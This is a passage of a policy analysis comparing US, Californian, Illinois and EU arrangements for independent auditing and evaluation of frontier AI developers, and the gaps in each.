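The White House Accord did not supply these missing powers. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, promising to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR reported that the accord signalled there would be no government regulation for now. Each company can choose its own auditor, and no court can enforce the promise.

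In Illinois, by contrast, compulsory annual audits are due to begin in 2028. A company can't skip a compulsory audit when it expects bad news, the way the FDA avoided its advisory committees. But annual audits don't follow the timing of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a single audit could have covered both, possibly after the second was already in use. A company with an undemanding safety policy will also pass easily if auditors only check whether it followed that policy.

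Two Californian bills proposed in 2025 concern auditors. As first proposed, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. This could encourage companies to submit to outside checks, but they would look for the most lenient certifier unless the state supervised certifiers closely. AB 1405, as first proposed, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and let people report them for misconduct. The register would help with conflicts of interest such as Accenture's only if the agency had clear rules on what other business an auditor may do.

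California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but a court can order a company to hand over documents that an evaluator would need permission to publish.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, ties outside evaluation more closely to release. Developers who sign it agree to have independent evaluators assess models that could pose the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must include the evaluators' reports or explain why there were none.

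OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for a developer to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The developer still chooses the evaluators, and they can't stop a launch. But the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so it could act on an evaluator's report if it received one.
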